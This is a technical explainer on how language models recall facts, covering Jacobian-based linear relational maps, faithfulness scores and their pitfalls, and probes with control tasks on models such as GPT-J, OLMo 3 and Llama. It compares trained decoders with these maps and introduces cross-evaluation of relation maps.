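The pattern disappears when the answer is in the prompt. If the prompt includes an earlier line with Warsaw as the capital of Poland, the top word goes straight from "St" to "Warsaw" at layer 16. Removing feedforward layers also reduces accuracy much less then. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 of them from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM and tested it on questions about the colours of objects. Accuracy fell by 17 points when the model could copy the word as written, and by 73 points, to 1%, when it had to capitalize the word. Copying seems to rely mostly on attention heads, and other researchers have extracted task vectors from heads rather than from feedforward layers.

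### Recall as a sum of partial contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that no single step retrieves the answer. They multiplied the output of each part of Pythia-2.8b by the unembedding to see which words it raises directly, and split each head's output by the token it came from. Four kinds of contribution add up at the last token:

- Subject heads attend to the subject and raise its attributes, whatever the question. One of them raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
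- Relation heads attend to words like "plays the sport of" and raise many sports, with almost no regard for the athlete.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feedforward layers raise the whole category of possible answers, and the correct one less than others in the category.

Their toy example is a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "no" always gets 1.5. For 12, "yes" wins by 2 to 1.5, and for 8, "no" wins by 1.5 to 1. Neither part alone can make "yes" win. Pythia's wrong guesses are also consistent with this kind of addition. Asked which country the Colosseum is in, it ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Albania fits only the relation, and Rome fits only the subject.

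Chughtai and colleagues used 106 handwritten prompts and mainly studied one model. They don't estimate how much each mechanism matters, and they describe the boundaries between types of attention head as somewhat arbitrary. Their method also misses any effect a component has through later layers, so a feedforward layer could do more than raise the scores of a category of answers.

Their account agrees with the transplant on one point, since a fixed Δ can only favour a whole class of words, which is what they see feedforward layers do. The two accounts differ on whether the attention heads bring the subject ("Poland") or its attributes ("Warsaw") to the last token. Lv and colleagues found both in the smallest GPT-2. One head at layer 9 copies the country to the last token, and its weights also map countries to some of the right capitals. The feedforward layer after the next attention step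 then makes the capital a stronger prediction than the country.

That layer's output looks useless under the logit lens, which gives both words a probability of zero. Lv and colleagues modelled the output as a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant vector, and kept only the part of the constant that lies in the plane of the two words' unembedding vectors. That part had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with "capital minus country", compared with 0.361 for the layer's full output. This is a translation found inside the model, but the projection inflates the similarity, since for any one pair of words a random direction in a plane would match that well about one time in ten.

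If many heads contribute to recall, the relation should be easier to identify from their separate outputs than from the total. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to identify the relation at the position just before the object. With five relations and five examples of each, classifiers given each head's output separately reached 91%, while those given the combined attention output reached at most 87%. Using only the part of each head's output that came from the subject's last token gave about 65%, so a large part of the information about the relation comes from other words, as expected from the second stage of recall.

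With 16 relations, results varied widely. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". Precision was lower for relations that have many possible objects, whose subjects and objects tend to be linked in other ways too, or for which the classifier drew on many heads. These are correlations, and Popovič and Färber stress that their method explains the classifier's decisions, not the model's. Their results show that the relation is readable at the last token, but not that the model uses one vector per relation.

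Facts that change over time allow a direct test of a shared vector. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They copied the state at the subject's last token from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. This increased the model's preference for the first year's answer, reduced its preference for the second year's, and left its preference for other years' answers about the same. In a second route, the prompt's last token attends directly to the year, and late feedforward layers turn that information into a preference for the right answer. The contributions of the two routes add up.

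Niwa and colleagues then tested whether changing the year adds a fixed vector to the subject's state. They estimated that vector from other subjects, and in all four models it reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect of the real state. Most of the change therefore depends on the subject, which no single added vector can express. An affine map can express it because its shift, (W − I)s + b, varies with the subject's state s (I is the identity matrix).

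## Estimating an affine map from subject to object

An affine map from subject to object is hard to estimate from a few examples. In GPT-J, W has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, and a regression on eight musicians and their instruments would leave nearly all of these entries undetermined. Hernandez and colleagues instead compute W from the network's derivatives, so one prompt is enough for a first estimate of the whole matrix.

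### The procedure

For the relation "plays the instrument", with the template "[subject] plays the", the steps are as follows.

1. Run the model on a list of musicians, keep the triples it completes correctly, and pick eight at random.
2. For each of the eight, write a prompt that gives the other seven as worked examples and ends with the eighth left open, such as "Miles Davis plays the".
3. Record s at the subject's last token, after a chosen middle layer, and o at the end of the prompt, after the final layer.
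4. Treat everything in between as a function o = F(s), with the rest of the prompt held fixed, and compute its Jacobian J at s. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of o changes with the j-th number of s.
5. Average over the eight prompts: W = mean(Jᵢ) and b = mean(F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ).
6. Multiply W by a constant β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J.
7. For a new musician, read s at the same layer, compute βWs + b, and apply the unembedding. The word with the highest score is the map's prediction.

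In the last step, one matrix multiplication and one addition replace all the layers after the one where s was read.

### Where the formulas come from

Near a point s₀, the tangent line approximates a function of one number: F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + F′(s₀)(s − s₀). This is the first-order Taylor expansion. When s and o are vectors, the Jacobian at s₀ takes the place of the slope:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

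The matrix J is the estimate of W, and the bracketed term, which doesn't depend on s, is the estimate of b. If F were exactly affine, J would be the same at every subject and a single prompt would give the exact map.

In a real model the eight Jacobians differ, so the procedure averages them. Hernandez and colleagues justify this by writing F(s) = Ws + b + ε(s) and assuming that both the error ε and its derivative average to zero over the subjects. Estimating b also requires the errors in the derivative to be unrelated to s, because the estimate multiplies each Jacobian by its own sᵢ.

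*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where F would be close to affine, using one-layer transformers that memorize invented facts. In its construction, a subject's vector is a sum of codes, one for each of its attributes, and a small feedforward network uses the relation to select the right code. For a fixed relation, this selection is a linear operation. Training produced networks with this structure too, and the feedforward network worked on new facts after the researchers froze it and changed only the subjects' vectors. Pretrained models may not work this way, but the result shows that training alone can give a transformer an affine F.

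### Why W needs scaling

If F(s) = tanh(s), an S-shaped curve that flattens out towards 1 and −1, then two subjects at s = 1 and s = −1 have outputs 0.76 and −0.76. The slope at both points is 1 − 0.76² ≈ 0.42 and b is zero, so the estimated map is 0.42s, which sends the first subject to 0.42 instead of 0.76. The line through the two points has a slope of 0.76, so W is too small by a factor of 0.76/0.42 ≈ 1.8. Multiplying W by β = 1.8 makes the map right for both subjects.

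The curve is fairly flat at the subjects and steep between them. The slope error has the same sign at both points, so averaging over more subjects like these would not remove it.

A language model may behave similarly. If it is confident that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, a small change to his state should hardly affect the output, but the path from his state to Cat Stevens's must cross a region where the prediction switches to "guitar". Hernandez and colleagues point to layer normalization, which discards changes in a vector's overall length, so W can have the right direction but the wrong size.

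Comparing the true change in the output between two subjects with the change that W predicts shows the size of the error. The true change was about 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes and their sports, 3.1 times for objects and their categories, 4.2 times for capital cities, and 4.3 times for first names and likely birthplaces.

GPT-J's β of 2.25 is lower than all four ratios because it was not chosen to match them. It is the value at which faithfulness agreed best across relations with the causality score, which is the share of edits computed from the inverted map that produce the intended new answer. The exact value matters little. Mean faithfulness is 0.43 without scaling (β = 1), stays at 0.59 from β = 2 to 2.5, and is still 0.52 at β = 5. With β = 0, the map no longer depends on the subject, so it gives the same word for every subject, which still matches GPT-J 17% of the time.

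It also matters how β enters b. Hernandez and colleagues scale W and leave b unchanged. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, scale the Jacobians inside b as well, which gives

prediction = mean[F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

This version starts from the average output for the eight reference subjects, called the anchor, and β amplifies the new subject's differences from them. Without scaling, the anchor dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject. Even with β = 3, the term that depends on the subject was only 0.4 to 0.8 times as long as the constant term in OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

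The two versions differ by (β − 1) times the mean of Jᵢsᵢ, which is the same for every subject. They agree on the tanh curve only because its two subjects are centred on zero. If the curve and both subjects move 10 units to the right, the version with unscaled b gives about 4.2 and 2.7 instead of 0.76 and −0.76, while the anchored version stays correct. In a language model, a constant shift like this favours the same words for every subject. GPT-J's maps work despite this, but if a map gives the same answer for every subject, the anchored version is worth trying.

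*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that the mean Jacobian without the constant term does nearly as well as the full affine map on changes of word form.

### Faithfulness and the 47 relations

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top word:

top word of unembedding(βWs + b) = top word of unembedding(F(s))

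Faithfulness measures agreement with the model, even when the model is wrong. Hernandez and colleagues tested their maps only on triples that the model answers correctly, so in their results a faithful prediction is also correct, at least in its first token.

Their dataset has 47 relations and about 11,000 subject–object pairs. It includes 26 factual relations (such as companies and their headquarters), 8 commonsense relations (such as fruits and their colours), 6 linguistic relations (such as verbs and their past tenses), and 7 that capture biases (such as occupations and the gender a model associates with them). GPT-J answered about half of the pairs correctly. The researchers averaged the results for each relation over 24 trials, each with a new random choice of eight examples.

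Mean faithfulness in GPT-J was 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across relations. The map's predictions matched the model's for more than 60% of subjects in 22 of 46 relations. A 47th relation was not tested because GPT-J knew too few of the answers. Faithfulness was highest, at 0.98, for adjectives and their comparatives, and lowest, at 0.06, for companies and their chief executives, even though GPT-J could name about 90 of the executives. A plain translation did much worse overall.

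A score means more when a relation has many possible objects. Capital cities scored 0.88 with 24 objects, while the gender associated with a personal characteristic scored 0.77 with only two.

The maps tend to work for the same relations in GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. The faithfulness of each relation's map in GPT-J had a rank correlation of 0.85 with its faithfulness in GPT-2 XL and 0.71 with its faithfulness in LLaMA-13B.

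### Which layer to read

The subject's state must come from a layer late enough for the state to contain the fact. For athletes and their sports, faithfulness in GPT-J is high from layer 7 to layer 17 of 28, then falls steeply.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that at this point the hidden state at "Messi" switches from encoding facts about Messi to predicting the next word of the text. In late layers, information about the next word may overwrite those facts. To test this, they removed the relation from the prompts, leaving lines like "Roger Federer tennis", so that the next word was the answer. Faithfulness then kept improving in the later layers.

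This test doesn't rule out another possible explanation that also predicts the improvement. The attention heads that carry the subject's attributes to the last token are in particular layers. If s comes from a layer after those, it has little effect on the output, so the Jacobian is close to zero and contains little information about the relation. In the shortened prompts, the subject's last token is also the last token of the prompt, so the output depends directly on s at every layer.

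The best layer also depends on what the map is for. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer for each relation that maximized the causality score, and got layers from the embedding up to layer 11. Editing stops working at an earlier layer than reading does, probably because the later tokens have by then picked up information from the original subject. Faithfulness is therefore a better criterion for a map that is only used to read facts, and it may favour a later layer. Rohweder and colleagues chose layers by faithfulness in OLMo 3 7B, and layer 17, about halfway through the network, was the best of six candidates for 15 of 28 relations.

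They acknowledge that their scores are somewhat too high because they chose the layer and β on the same subjects they used for scoring. Three separate groups of subjects would be better: one to estimate W and b, one to choose the layer and β, and one to measure faithfulness.

### Examples, wording and cost

Most relations gain little from more than five examples. Hernandez and colleagues used eight because that was the most that would fit on their graphics card.

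The examples can include ones that the model gets wrong. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated maps for OLMo 7B from sets of examples of which the model answered all, half or none correctly, and found no considerable difference in quality. This helps with small or partly trained models, which may not answer eight examples correctly for a relation. The paper also fits a separate β for each relation, because a shared value could put some relations at a disadvantage.

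The wording of the prompt had little effect in GPT-J. Four prompts asking for a capital gave faithfulness between 0.84 and 0.87, and three asking for an occupation gave 0.41 to 0.46. Maps estimated from prompts with worked examples also worked about as well on states from a text that contained only the subject. A subject at the start of a text can have a hidden state with an abnormally large norm. Rohweder and colleagues had this problem with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and solved it by putting a line break before the subject.

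Most of the computation goes into the Jacobian. Computing it in full takes one backward pass through the network for each number in the output state, or 4,096 passes per example for a state of 4,096 numbers. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) needed about 30 minutes per relation for a single layer.

Making a prediction, however, requires only the products Jᵢs, each of which takes a small, fixed number of passes. Rohweder and colleagues first differentiate u·F(sᵢ) with respect to sᵢ, where u is a placeholder vector, to get Jᵢᵀu. They then differentiate (Jᵢᵀu)·s with respect to u to get Jᵢs. This requires an attention implementation that supports second derivatives, and the fastest ones don't. The saving also shrinks as the number of subjects grows, because each new subject needs eight new products, whereas a stored W works for all of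 them.

W can be stored in fewer than 16.8 million numbers because, in GPT-J, faithfulness stops improving once W has a rank of about 256. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) shows that the maps for many relations can be compressed together without losing much accuracy.

Hernandez and colleagues have published their code for estimating the map, with a demonstration notebook. David Chanin's PyTorch library *linear-relational* uses a list of prompts, with the subject and answer marked, to estimate a map. The user sets the subject layer and the object layer, and the object layer doesn't have to be the final one.

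### When the first token is not the answer

The final hidden state predicts only the next token, so faithfulness compares only the first token of each answer. This is harmless for most relations, since on average 93% of a relation's objects have a unique first token in GPT-J's vocabulary. But the 962 mothers' names in the dataset have only 380 distinct first tokens, and the 69 universities have only 37, because many begin with "University".

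The university result for OLMo 3 7B shows that faithfulness can be misleading. The model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that ignored the person and always gave "University" would score 59%, the same faithfulness that Rohweder and colleagues report.

Numbers cause a similar problem. OLMo 3's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so at first the map and the model both predicted a space for every president's birth year, and faithfulness was 1.0. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 0.74. LLaMA-13B splits years into single digits, and every birth year starts with "1", so Hernandez and colleagues left out the two relations about years for that model. Before trusting a score, it helps to count the different first tokens the model produces and work out what a constant answer would score.

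### Results on newer models

Rohweder and colleagues estimated maps for OLMo 3 7B on the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities, such as people, countries and companies. The table compares some of their results with those for GPT-J.

| Relation | Layer used in GPT-J | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country → largest city | 10 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Country → capital | 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
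| Athlete → sport | 6 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Country → currency | 3 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| City → country | 2 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Landmark → country | 6 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Company → headquarters | 6 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Person → mother | 6 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Company → chief executive | 6 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Over all 28 relations, the average is about 0.65 for OLMo 3 7B and 0.52 for GPT-J. This difference doesn't prove that newer models are more linear, because the OLMo maps had a separate β for each relation and a layer chosen for faithfulness, while the GPT-J maps shared one β and used layers chosen for editing. The extremes are more informative, because maps for capitals and largest cities work well in both models, and maps for parents and chief executives fail in both. Rohweder and colleagues also estimated maps for GPT-J and five other models, including Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.8 27B. They found that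 faithfulness varied widely across relations, and they could partly predict this variation from the subjects' states alone.

Valer and colleagues had less success with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used whole sentences as subjects, and the relations were questions about a sentence's language and tense, whether it states an opinion, and whether it is true. The Jacobian map came close to a trained linear probe only on truth. On tense it failed in both models, although the probe matched the models' answers with F1 scores above 0.90. In two other cases the map appeared to predict the model well only because the model kept giving the same few answers, such as "False" for nearly any sentence.

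The range of β values may also have been too small. In four of the eight combinations of model and question, the best β was 5.0, the largest value tried. The comparison also favored the probe, which was trained on thousands of sentences and chose among at most 20 fixed answers. Even so, the probe's success on tense shows that tense was linearly decodable where the Jacobian estimate failed to recover it. A relation may still be linear when its estimated map fails, and a decoder trained on more examples may find it.

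## Choosing between a translation, an affine map and a nonlinear decoder

The Jacobian map is one way to get from a subject's hidden state to the object. A translation has far fewer numbers to estimate, a decoder trained on many examples may recover information that the Jacobian map misses, and a nonlinear decoder can represent relations that no affine map can. But the more a decoder can represent, the harder it is to tell whether its success comes from the language model or from the decoder's training.

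### What each family can represent

Suppose the states for four cities have only two coordinates. The first encodes the country and the second separates cities within a country. For the relation "is located in", the output state is (2, 1) for France and (−2, 1) for Germany. The vector b is (0, 1), the average of o − s over the four cities. The matrix W keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero.

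| City | State s | Translation, s + b | Affine map, Ws + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 4) | (2, 5) | (2, 1) |
| Lyon | (2, −4) | (2, −3) | (2, 1) |
| Berlin | (−2, 4) | (−2, 5) | (−2, 1) |
| Munich | (−2, −4) | (−2, −3) | (−2, 1) |

The translation leaves the vectors for Paris and Lyon 8 units apart, while the affine map sends both to the same point because they differ only in a direction that its matrix W maps to zero.

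A translation can still give "France" for both Paris and Lyon if the unembedding ignores the difference that remains between their states. Suppose instead that the unembedding scores "France" as twice the first coordinate and "Paris" as the sum of the two coordinates. After the translation, the state for Paris scores 4 for "France" and 7 for "Paris", so the prediction is "Paris". After the affine map, the scores are 4 and 3, so the prediction is "France". The translation fails because it keeps the information that separates Paris from Lyon, which raises the score for "Paris". GPT-J's maps need a rank of only about 256, so they can discard more than 90% of the directions in the subject's state.

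Researchers who build vectors for databases of relation triples ran into the same problem. Their simplest method, TransE, learns one vector per entity and one translation per relation. According to *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Multiple Relation Projections* (2018), it works well for one-to-one relations but not for many-to-one or one-to-many relations. Training adjusts the entities' vectors and pushes entities that share a partner towards nearly the same vector, even if they have little else in common. A later method, TransR, multiplies the entities' vectors by a matrix for each relation before adding the translation. According to *LineaRE* (2020), these matrices require too much computation for large databases.

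An affine map has a limit too. If the map and the unembedding give the same word for two subjects' states, they also give that word for every state on the straight line between those two, because the difference between any two words' scores changes linearly along the line. Suppose the states for 1, 2 and 3 lie evenly spaced on a line and the relation is "is odd or even". A map that gives "odd" for 1 and 3 must also give "odd" for 2. A small network with one hidden layer has no such restriction. The affine map would also work if the states encoded parity in a separate direction.

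### What eight examples can determine

In a model of width 4,096, a translation has 4,096 unknowns, and each example gives an estimate of all of them. An affine map has 16,777,216 unknowns in W and 4,096 in b. Eight examples give 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 equations, about one for every 512 unknowns, so infinitely many affine maps fit them perfectly.

Regression usually selects whichever of these maps has the smallest W. Its outputs are always mixtures of the eight output states in the training data, so for a relation like "capital of", it is unlikely to produce the capital of a ninth country. The Jacobian map avoids this problem by using derivatives instead of a fit.

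Hernandez and colleagues compared five approximations of GPT-J:

- the identity, which is the logit lens applied to s
- a translation, with b estimated from the eight examples
- a linear regression from s to o, fitted to eight examples
- the Jacobian map computed from the subject's input embedding, before any layer has processed it
- the Jacobian map computed from a later layer

The Jacobian map computed from the subject's intermediate-layer state was the most faithful for all four types of relation. The gap between it and the Jacobian map computed from the subject's embedding shows how much the early layers add to the subject's state. The identity and the translation, which have no fitted matrix, both scored low, so the matrix improves faithfulness. For companies and their chief executives, no method got above 6%.

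The constant term contributes little on its own. Rohweder and colleagues tested maps for OLMo 3 7B on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The full map gave the correct capital for 12 of them, while the constant term without βWs gave none. For 24 athletes and their sports, the full map was correct for 22 and the constant term for 6.

The regression result says little about trained maps in general, since eight examples are too few for any regression of this size.

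### Word forms need the matrix, other relations need the constant too

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Eric Xia and Jugal Kalita tested the matrix with and without the constant term. They measured faithfulness in GPT-J on held-out word pairs from the BATS benchmark, which has 40 relations with 50 pairs each.

| Map | 14 relations between word forms | Other relations |
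|---|---|---|
| βWs + b | 95% | 61% |
| Ws | 90% | 40% |

Xia and Kalita also tried two maps that only add a vector to s. Both failed on word forms, such as "society" to "societies", but did well on many relations of meaning and world knowledge. In Llama-7b, Ws scored 56% and the full map 68% on plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. On a relation between things and their colours, Ws scored 19%, s + b 45%, and the full map 70%.

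The number of different answers probably explains much of this. The 50 plurals have 47 different first tokens, so the map has to preserve which word it was given, and a constant can't do that. There are few colours, and a constant that favours colour words already rules out most of the wrong answers.

Because s comes from a middle layer and o from the final layer, W may have to convert from one layer's coordinates to the other's as well as represent the relation. Analogies between older word vectors need no such conversion, since they compare vectors from the same space. This may explain why the result here differs from the one for word vectors, where simple differences worked best on grammar.

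An affine map can in principle send many subjects to the same object, as the example of Paris and Lyon shows. Xia and Kalita suggest that linear maps suit such relations less well, but data from OLMo 3 7B don't support this. Across 28 relations, Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness tended to be slightly higher for relations with more subjects per object (a rank correlation of 0.36, p = 0.064). This is partly because a relation with few answers is easier to guess.

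### Training an affine decoder on more examples

Regression becomes practical with more subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues trained affine maps for facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages in five models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B. They limited W to rank 512, which reduces its parameters from 16.8 million to 4.2 million at width 4,096. The training loss was 1 minus the cosine similarity between Ws + b and the unembedding vector for the first token of the correct answer. They chose this loss because squared error had made the output vectors shrink.

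They trained on 80% of the subjects and tested on the rest, ranking the correct answer against the whole vocabulary. Their score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the score averaged 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. The best layer was usually 50–80% of the way through the network.

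Ravfogel and colleagues had compiled these facts with the help of a language model, so they repeated the test on T-REx, testing each model only on facts it could recall. In three models, the maps ranked the right word first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer.

### Training on the model's own answers

For relations with a short list of possible answers, Valer and colleagues trained a much smaller decoder. It has a weight vector w and a constant c for each answer y, and gives that answer a probability q(y) proportional to exp(w·s + c). For a question with three possible answers, the decoder has 12,291 parameters in Llama-3.1-8B.

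The training data need no correct answers. For each sentence, the researchers prompt the model with a question and the options, such as "True" and "False", and record the probabilities p(y) it assigns to them. They then run the model on the sentence alone and take its hidden state s. Training makes q match p by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over sentences:

KL = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

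The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The formula printed in the paper inverts the ratio to q(y)/p(y), which gives the negative of the divergence. Minimizing that would push the decoder's distribution away from the model's. The reported values are positive, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

The experiments used 8,000 to 10,000 sentences for each of four attributes, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. As a baseline, Valer and colleagues trained the same decoder after shuffling the hidden states among the sentences. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the model's top answer, using states from the middle layer.

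| Attribute | Possible answers | Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled | Llama-3.1-8B, decoder | Gemma-2-2B, shuffled | Gemma-2-2B, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Tense | 3 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Fact or opinion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True or false | 2 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The Jacobian map came close to the trained decoder only on truth, where it was slightly worse in Llama and slightly better in Gemma (0.92 against 0.90). On tense in Gemma, it reached only 0.48.

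The two results for "fact or opinion" have different explanations. Llama scores only 0.63 against the correct labels, about the same as always choosing the more common label, but the decoder still predicts Llama's answers, including the wrong ones, with a score of 0.88. Gemma gives almost the same probabilities for every sentence, so there is little to decode. Valer and colleagues detect such cases with a collapse score, which is 1 when every sentence gets the same distribution and near 0 when the model answers confidently and uses all the options. Gemma's collapse score was 0.91 on this task and 0.05 on tense.

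A linear classifier trained only on Llama's top answers matched them about as often as the first decoder did, but its probabilities were much further off. On tense, its KL divergence was 0.76, compared with 0.02 for the first decoder. The simpler training is enough if only the top answer matters.

Language and tense were already easy to decode in early layers, while decoding of opinion and truth peaked in the middle layers. In Llama, the wording of the options made almost no difference for truth, with "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" and "Yes/No" all scoring 0.93 or 0.94. Asking about the sentence's language in Italian instead of English lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.90.

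All of these are attributes of sentences with at most 20 possible answers. The design would not work for a relation like "capital of", in which nearly every subject has a different answer. If Peru is in the test set, "Lima" never occurs as an answer in training, so its weight vector gets no positive examples. For such relations the decoder has to produce a vector that the model's own unembedding can map to a token, as the maps trained by Ravfogel and colleagues do.

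### When the decoder learns the task itself

A trained decoder may do well because it has learned the task from its training examples, and even a linear decoder can do this. The training set for truth had about 7,300 sentences. With states of 4,096 numbers, a linear classifier can fit almost any random assignment of "true" and "false" to that many sentences, so a perfect score on the training data is not evidence that the states encode truth.

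Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure a decoder's capacity to memorize. They studied decoders that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types, using the hidden states of ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a decoder could learn the labels only by memorizing them word by word. They defined a decoder's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

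| Decoder | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear decoder gains 0.1 points on the real task and is far better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units reduced memorizing with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Using fewer training examples or the right amount of weight decay could also help, but dropout (randomly switching off parts of the decoder during training), the most popular remedy, did not reliably help.

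A decoder can do well on a control task by memorizing words, because the same words occur in the training and test sentences. Holding out whole subjects removes that advantage, since a random label for Miles Davis doesn't help predict the label for Carol Jantsch. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, gives this as one reason for not using control tasks.

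Testing on held-out subjects doesn't rule out every shortcut, though. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained decoders with one hidden layer on six models and tested them on unseen inputs. When the task was to name an object's colour, the right answer was among the decoder's top ten words 82–88% of the time. A control decoder, trained after shuffling the answers among the objects, did as well or better, at 88–99%. There are so few colours that a list of the ten most common nearly always includes the right one, which means the decoder's accuracy alone doesn't show that the colour can be decoded.

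The same kind of decoder reached 91% on the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, against 35% for its control and 8% for the logit lens. Nadaf concludes that the model encodes the letter nonlinearly. The comparison doesn't establish that, because the only linear decoders tested were the logit lens and a version of it that only rescales and shifts each coordinate. A fully trained linear decoder might also have found the letter.

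A control is most useful when it targets the shortcut a decoder is suspected of using. The decoders in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier positions in the chain, so a decoder could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. For a relation between people and their native languages, the analogous control might assign a random language to each first name, since "Pierre" alone suggests French.

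Selectivity also has limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. The control score thus depends on the states as well as the decoder, so selectivity is safer for comparing decoders on the same states than for comparing models. Even a selective decoder may read something the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews evidence that decoders can pick up properties that play no part in the task a network was trained for. The Jacobian has an advantage here because it measures how the model's own output responds to the subject's state.

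### A rule for choosing

Use the simplest decoder that matches the model on held-out subjects, and move to a larger one only when the data can support it.

1. Work out the score for always giving the model's most common answer. If the model gives nearly the same answer for every subject, choose different subjects or a different relation, because no decoder can be tested on this one.
2. With fewer than about a hundred subjects, estimate a Jacobian map from five to eight of them and a translation from the same ones. Keep the translation if it does as well on the rest, which is most likely when there are few possible answers.
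3. If the Jacobian map fails and there are hundreds of subjects or more, train a linear decoder. For up to about 20 answers, train one weight vector per answer on the model's own probabilities. For more, train a low-rank affine map and read its output with the unembedding.
4. Try a nonlinear decoder only if the trained linear one fails too. Start with a small hidden layer, and accept the result only if it clearly beats both the linear decoder and a control decoder of the same size. Such a result shows that the state contains the answer, but it gives no matrix to invert for editing.

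## Checking whether a map encodes the relation or only a type of answer

A map can match the model on new subjects and still represent something simpler than the relation it is named after. For example, a map for "is the capital of" takes Rome to Italy. It may do this because Rome is a capital, or it may give the country most closely linked to any subject, in which case it would also take pizza and the Colosseum to Italy. Testing it on more capitals can't distinguish these possibilities, because both kinds of map give the same answers for capitals.

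Christ and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) therefore applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, a test they call cross-evaluation.

### A small cross-evaluation table

The result is a square table with one row per map and one column per set of subjects. Each cell shows the share of that column's subjects for which that row's map gives the right answer. The numbers below are invented and assume ten subjects per relation.

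| Map estimated from | Landmark → country | Food → country | Fruit → colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark → country | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Food → country | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Fruit → colour | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| *Always the commonest answer* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The experimenter fills the second cell in the first row by applying the landmark map to the hidden states of ten foods. Seven predictions are right, such as Japan for sushi. Sushi isn't located in Japan the way a landmark is, so a map for "is located in" should fail here. The score of 0.7 is close to the food map's 0.8, which suggests that both maps give the country linked to the subject.

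The last row shows the baseline score from always giving the most common answer. If four of the ten fruits are red, a map that gives "red" for every fruit scores 0.4, so the colour map's 0.5 is weak evidence that it encodes anything about individual fruits. Each baseline applies to every cell in its column, including those off the diagonal.

### Relations with interchangeable maps

Starting from the 47 relations in Hernandez and colleagues, Christ and colleagues ran cross-evaluation on GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Most maps scored highest on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one.

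Some of these overlaps are easy to understand. Three relations assign a gender to an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic, and each of their maps scored about 0.65 on all three. The occupation map scored higher on characteristics than the characteristic map did. The maps for the inside and outside colours of fruits were also interchangeable, although both scored only about 0.3. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the plain adjective.

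The gender result is weaker evidence than it looks, because always giving the more common of the two answers scores at least 0.5. Overlaps between country relations are better evidence, because there are many possible countries.

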